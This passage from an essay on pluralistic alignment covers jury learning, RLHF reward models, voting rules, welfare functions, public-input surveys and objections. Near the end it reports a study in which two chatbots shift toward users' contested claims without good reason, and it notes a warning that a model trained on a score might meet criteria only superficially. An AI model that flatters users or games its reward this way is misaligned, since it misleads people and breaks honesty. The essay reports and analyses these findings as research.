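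*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* offers stronger evidence for different standards between individuals than between groups. It examines HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts that three annotators each marked as hate speech, offensive or normal. Of 950 test posts on which they disagreed, 405 (42.6%) were split only between hate speech and offensive. Annotators also highlighted the words behind their decision. In 58.2% of cases where two annotators labelled one of these posts differently, more than half of the words that either had highlighted were highlighted by both. These pairs noticed much the same words but judged them differently, which makes carelessness an unlikely explanation. But the dataset has no demographic information, and three annotators per post are too few to distinguish a group's standard from a personal one or to rule out noise.

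The study's per-annotator model did poorly on disputed posts, but it averaged its predictions for 106 annotators with equal weight. Jury learning replaces this one-person-one-vote rule, so the result does not count against choosing a jury.

### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is inferring an individual's behaviour from their group's average. White annotators may be more likely on average to call African-American English toxic, for instance, but a particular White annotator may not be. Gordon and colleagues reply that their system models individuals and doesn't treat a group as having a single opinion. The interface shows where each juror stands among the other members of their group, and it blocks groups with too few people to fill the juries. They concede that reducing the results to one verdict can still encourage the fallacy.

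Their reply deals with prediction better than with selection. A developer who reserves four seats for women gets four distinct women, but may have assumed that women will bring a particular view. If opinions vary much more within groups than between them, that assumption will often be wrong. Filling seats by attitude, or choosing named annotators, would give the developer more control over the outcome.

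Group seats can also be justified without predicting anyone's opinion. Fleisig and colleagues argue that the people a comment targets should help judge it because they bear the harm and have the most relevant experience. On that view, a targeted group has a claim to seats even if its members agree with everyone else.

### Power, deliberation and privacy

Whoever chooses the jurors has power over the verdict. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could exclude an affected group or seat racists, and that the resulting model would be racist. They claim to improve the process but do not guarantee a fair outcome. They want organisations to publish the composition of their juries and let the public try out others. They also suggest that affected people could object to the selection, much as American lawyers can challenge the removal of a juror on impermissible grounds. These safeguards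 all depend on the organisation's cooperation. The search for counterfactual juries could also help a developer get a particular result, since it identifies which seats to change.

Fleisig and colleagues add that a well-meaning developer may not recognise whom a comment attacks, or may pick jurors who confirm the developer's own view. They instead let software identify the targeted group. On 100 comments they labelled by hand, it named exactly the right groups 58% of the time. Even with this software, someone still has to decide whether the targeted group's opinion should carry special weight.

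Some products don't have to apply the same verdict to every user. In *Learning from Personal Preferences*, Jiang, Ustun and Hullman (2024) propose training several models, each specialised for a different segment of the population. This could suit recommendations, where two people can receive different results, but when a shared forum deletes a comment, it disappears for everyone.

Another objection is that simulated jurors never talk to each other. Real jurors can explain an unfamiliar slur or persuade someone that a remark was a joke, but a predicted vote cannot respond to reasons the annotator never heard. Gordon and colleagues answer that they borrow only two features of a jury, group voting and a way of selecting members, and that real deliberation has its own faults, such as pushing groups towards extremes. This is a fair defence of the software, but it weakens the comparison with a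 jury, since much of a real jury's authority comes from hearing the evidence and arguing about it.

Platforms might also use a jury to avoid taking a position, and blame the jurors for unpopular decisions. Gordon and colleagues insist that the organisation remains responsible. They leave open who should operate the tool, which comments should go to a jury and what happens when a human moderator disagrees with the verdict. Until a platform settles these questions in public, it could still present its own choices as the jury's.

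Annotators lose some privacy. Assembling a diverse jury may require facts such as their sexual orientation, which an attacker might recover from the model or link to other records. The unique profiles in the 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues show how few details can identify someone within a dataset. Fleisig and colleagues would ask fewer intrusive questions and rely more on people's online habits and opinions, though they warn that detailed answers can identify people too. Gordon and colleagues suggest telling annotators about the risk and investigating differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person. This technique would reduce jury learning's accuracy, because most of the method's improvement came from what it learned about individuals.

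## Whose preferences should train a language model

Chatbots raise the same problem as toxicity filters, because their developers also train them on pooled human judgments. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read two or more answers to a prompt and say which they prefer. The developer uses these preferences to train a reward model that scores answers, and then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model normally takes the prompt and the answer as input, but no information about the annotators.

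Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry assumption, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

When 60% of pooled comparisons favour A over B, the best-fitting gap between a reward model's scores for the two is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether everyone would pick A six times out of ten, or 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B. Asking the same people to make the same comparison twice would distinguish the two cases.

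Training then exaggerates the split. Developers usually penalise the language model for drifting from its earlier behaviour, with β setting the strength of the penalty. The best balance between reward and penalty multiplies the model's original odds of giving A rather than B by e^(gap/β). If the odds start even and β is 0.1, they become about 58 to 1, so the model gives A about 98% of the time, even if 40% of people always prefer B.

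### Pooled comparisons as a voting rule

With only two answers, the reward model gives the higher score to the one most annotators prefer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when there are more than two, the model follows a different voting rule and ranks them by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model free to give each answer any score. It allows for "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity.

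Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most annotators prefer A. Without C, which every annotator ranks below B, A would have won.

Annotators can exploit this rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretend to rank C above B, then B's count falls to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6.

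B may be the better compromise here, since nobody ranks it last, so Borda count is not obviously unfair. But a developer who pools comparisons has adopted a voting rule, perhaps without knowing it, and Gordon argues that developers should make such choices deliberately and openly.

Comparisons also don't show how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose that including this information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point and the other 20% better off by 10. Including it gains an average of 1.2 points per user, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit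 from comparisons alone. Pooling people's comparisons does recover it when individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved pattern for every answer, which is plausible for careless mistakes but not for the Pell Grant. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also propose a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons favored the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one, without telling the model which was which. In one version, the answers accounted for only 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when they trained on one goal at a time, so the method detected the conflict between the goals. Another version, which scored each answer by the bottom of its range, rated the harmful answer higher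 on 13.4% of prompts designed to elicit one, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model. A range of scores can reveal that people disagree about an answer, but it doesn't show who disagrees. Gordon makes the same objection to soft labels.

### From a jury to a welfare function

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms of pluralistic alignment that developers could aim for instead. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

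The paper also turns jury learning into a way of evaluating language models. The developer chooses a jury and estimates, for each juror, a function that rates any answer to any prompt. A welfare function then combines the jurors' ratings into one score, which the developer can use for testing or training. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a family of such functions:

w = ((1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

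Here n is the number of jurors, jᵢ is juror i's rating, and α controls how much extra weight low ratings get. At α = 0 the result is the ordinary average. At α = 1, where the formula breaks down, the geometric mean takes its place (multiply the n ratings and take the nth root). As α grows, the result approaches the rating of the least satisfied juror. In an invented case with three jurors, the choice of α decides which answer wins:

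| Rule | Answer A (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | Answer B (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 0.63 | 0.57 | A |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 0.43 | 0.56 | B |
| Least satisfied juror (α → ∞) | 0.10 | 0.50 | B |

The preferred answer changes at an α of about 0.4, and the ratings provide no basis for choosing a value above or below that. A developer could instead count the jurors whose ratings pass a threshold, but the result depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, A wins by two jurors to none, and with a threshold of 0.4, B wins by three to two.

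Sorensen and colleagues warn that majority rules allow a tyranny of the majority, and that averages can give fanatics too much influence. Under the least-satisfied rule, a juror who rates everything harshly could decide every case. Estimating each juror's function may take a lot of data, and these rules depend on how good each juror thinks an answer is, which ordinary RLHF comparisons don't record.

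The paper also reports a 2024 experiment on how alignment training changes the range of a model's answers. Sorensen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and a personality questionnaire before and after this training. They then measured the distance between the models' answers and the human distribution, with 0 meaning the two matched. The distance from American survey answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. For GPT-3, the distance hardly changed on the American answers and fell on the personality questions, though it was unclear whether the two versions tested were a true before-and-after pair. Their explanation is that initial training pushes a model to reproduce the proportions of views in its data, while alignment training does not.

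More recently, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also found that models' answers are narrow. The preferences of 15,000 people, in representative samples from five countries, varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading language models. Because the study compared people with finished models, it can't show that alignment training caused the narrowness. It also found that the candidate answers used to collect preferences are often too alike. If they all take the same position, a dissenter's ranking can't reveal what that person would have preferred. Prompting a model to write deliberately different candidates greatly improved how well alignment methods learned people's differing preferences.

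### Asking the public

Gordon was a core contributor to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt, three of which OpenAI had generated to cover different realistic opinions. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate support for the Spec itself, because the ranking model was already trained on data about human preferences and could have relied on those preferences where the Spec is vague.

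OpenAI turned the gaps into proposed amendments. It adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside because they conflicted with its principles or weren't feasible. But it focused on preferences that participants shared, which leaves out the disagreements central to Gordon's argument. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone in such cases, and suggests that later work could define several defaults for different value systems.

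The survey led to changes in the Spec, which the 2025 report announced, but its effect on deployed models is less clear. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company trains its models towards the Spec, but that training may lag behind it or produce behaviour that conflicts with it. The survey therefore probably had some influence on later models, but neither account traces a change in any model's behaviour to it.

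Rankings also leave out people's reasons. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria that participants in the same survey had rated from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), including some they had written themselves. The cleaned dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Some conflict directly. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include the relevant Islamic context.

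The full version of CoVal keeps these conflicts. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt and, as Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge, often reflects the dominant views among participants. But even scores from the full version hide disagreement, because the formula uses each criterion's average rating. If half the participants rate a criterion 8 and half rate it −8, the average is 0, and the criterion counts for as much as one that nobody cares about. Hitzig and colleagues published the underlying data partly so that others could try different ways of combining them.

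Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores by having 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. The higher-scoring answer won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, and the scores correctly ordered about 75% of pairs in the crowd's combined ranking. As with jury learning, the group was easier to predict than its members. They present CoVal mainly as a diagnostic and research tool and do not report using it to change a deployed model. They warn that a model trained to maximise the score might learn to satisfy the criteria superficially.

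### Preferences that change on reflection

Surveys like these treat a person's ranking as a record of their values. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Gordon's group at MIT, gives a reason to doubt this. The study's software maps how different answers follow from decisions about matters such as the user's goal and the harm that helping could cause. For alignment questions, a map contains 394 possible answers on average.

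Five computer science graduate students each chose a contested request from CoVal. They spent about ten minutes ranking four answers, then wrote a specification describing the ideal answer and the considerations that should govern it. After about 35 minutes exploring the map, all five revised their specifications, and two changed the ideal answer. One had first wanted the assistant to answer a question about skin-whitening products by saying that they promote a harmful beauty standard, but now wanted it to explain the history and the market, then ask what the user wished to explore. The other added a second ideal answer. Of the remaining three, two still wanted a refusal but added a reason or an offer of help, and one added three considerations. Confidence fell for two students, one of whom said "more clarity makes me less confident", and rose for the other three.

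A person could rank the same four answers identically every time and still abandon that ranking after seeing a fifth, which complicates Gordon's earlier work. Repeated labelling would record the ranking as a settled opinion, but it may depend on which options the person saw and how much time they had.

Five people can show that such changes happen, but not how often. Even if the students had been a random sample, two out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 5% and 85%. But they all came from one university, and Ye and colleagues had looked for people likely to hold views on alignment already. The study also had no comparison group that spent another 35 minutes thinking without the software, so the extra time or the invitation to revise might explain some of the changes. The software could also have steered the students, since a language model generated the options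 and a single alignment researcher helped to calibrate them. If reflection does often change people's minds, developers will have to decide whether to train on first reactions or on considered views, which cost far more to collect.

### Objections to pluralistic alignment

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) call jury pluralism "poorly named". Real jurors are supposed to apply the law regardless of their own preferences, so that any competent jury would reach the same verdict, whereas the jurors in Gordon's method are there to express their own preferences. Leibo and colleagues point out that RLHF raters can work like real jurors if the developer tells them to apply a rubric, which Röttger and colleagues would call prescriptive annotation.

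Gordon and his colleagues object more broadly to making one model represent everybody. They would rather have many systems under different authorities. A provider would supply a base model with the fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards, and communities and app developers would adapt copies of it to their own norms. A comedy-writing assistant for a conservative religious country could follow different norms from one for a secular country, and people could choose the system that suited them. On this view, the most important thing is whether people accept the way a decision was made as legitimate, even when they dislike the result.

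Personalisation would remove many conflicts that arise only because strangers share a chatbot, but not disagreement inside each community. A parenting forum with its own model would still have to decide whether non-parents get a say. Many users will also never choose or adjust a system, so whoever sets the defaults will keep a good deal of power. Leibo and colleagues themselves say that the hard problem is getting larger groups to tolerate smaller ones they find unacceptable, which personalisation does not solve.

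Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object that a model which agrees with every user can look pluralistic, because its answers as a whole reflect the public's range of views, even though no user encounters a contrary one. They want models to acknowledge the limits of a view, point out conflicts between values, and change position only when given a reason.

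Vishwarupe and colleagues tested this with 198 scripted conversations on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 on GPT-4o, both of which newer models have since overtaken. In each conversation, the user made a contested claim and then insisted on a stronger version without offering a new argument. Claude moved towards the user's view 73.2% of the time and GPT-4o 81.4%. Human coders judged that only 18.4% of Claude's changes of position, and 11.2% of GPT-4o's, rested on a good reason. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the coders had to record a capitulation whenever the basis for a change was unclear. In a third of the scripts for Claude, the user's original claim was also broadly correct, so some movement towards it may have been justified. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the study illustrative and recognise that someone still has to decide what counts as a good reason, so Gordon's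 question also applies to the people who grade the conversations.

Another objection is that some matters should not be put to a vote. OpenAI sets rules that neither users nor developers can override, on matters such as help with catastrophic or violent acts. In its public-input work, proposals to change higher-level rules were less likely to succeed. Reviewers also considered dangers that someone ranking individual answers would have no reason to think about, such as mass political manipulation. The company is defending its own authority, but the objection has force, because a large majority in favour of a dangerous answer would not make it safe.

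Advocates of pluralism accept some version of this limit. Sorensen and colleagues allow safety restrictions on what counts as a reasonable answer, and distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones. But they define a correct answer as one that someone can conclusively verify or that the overwhelming majority of people would agree with, and an answer can count as reasonable if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Under those definitions, a popular falsehood could qualify as reasonable and a nearly universal one as correct. People also disagree about which questions are factual. Criticism of pseudoscience was one of the areas where OpenAI's participants departed most from the Spec, so a developer who exempts questions of fact from the vote must first decide, against some of the public, which questions those are.
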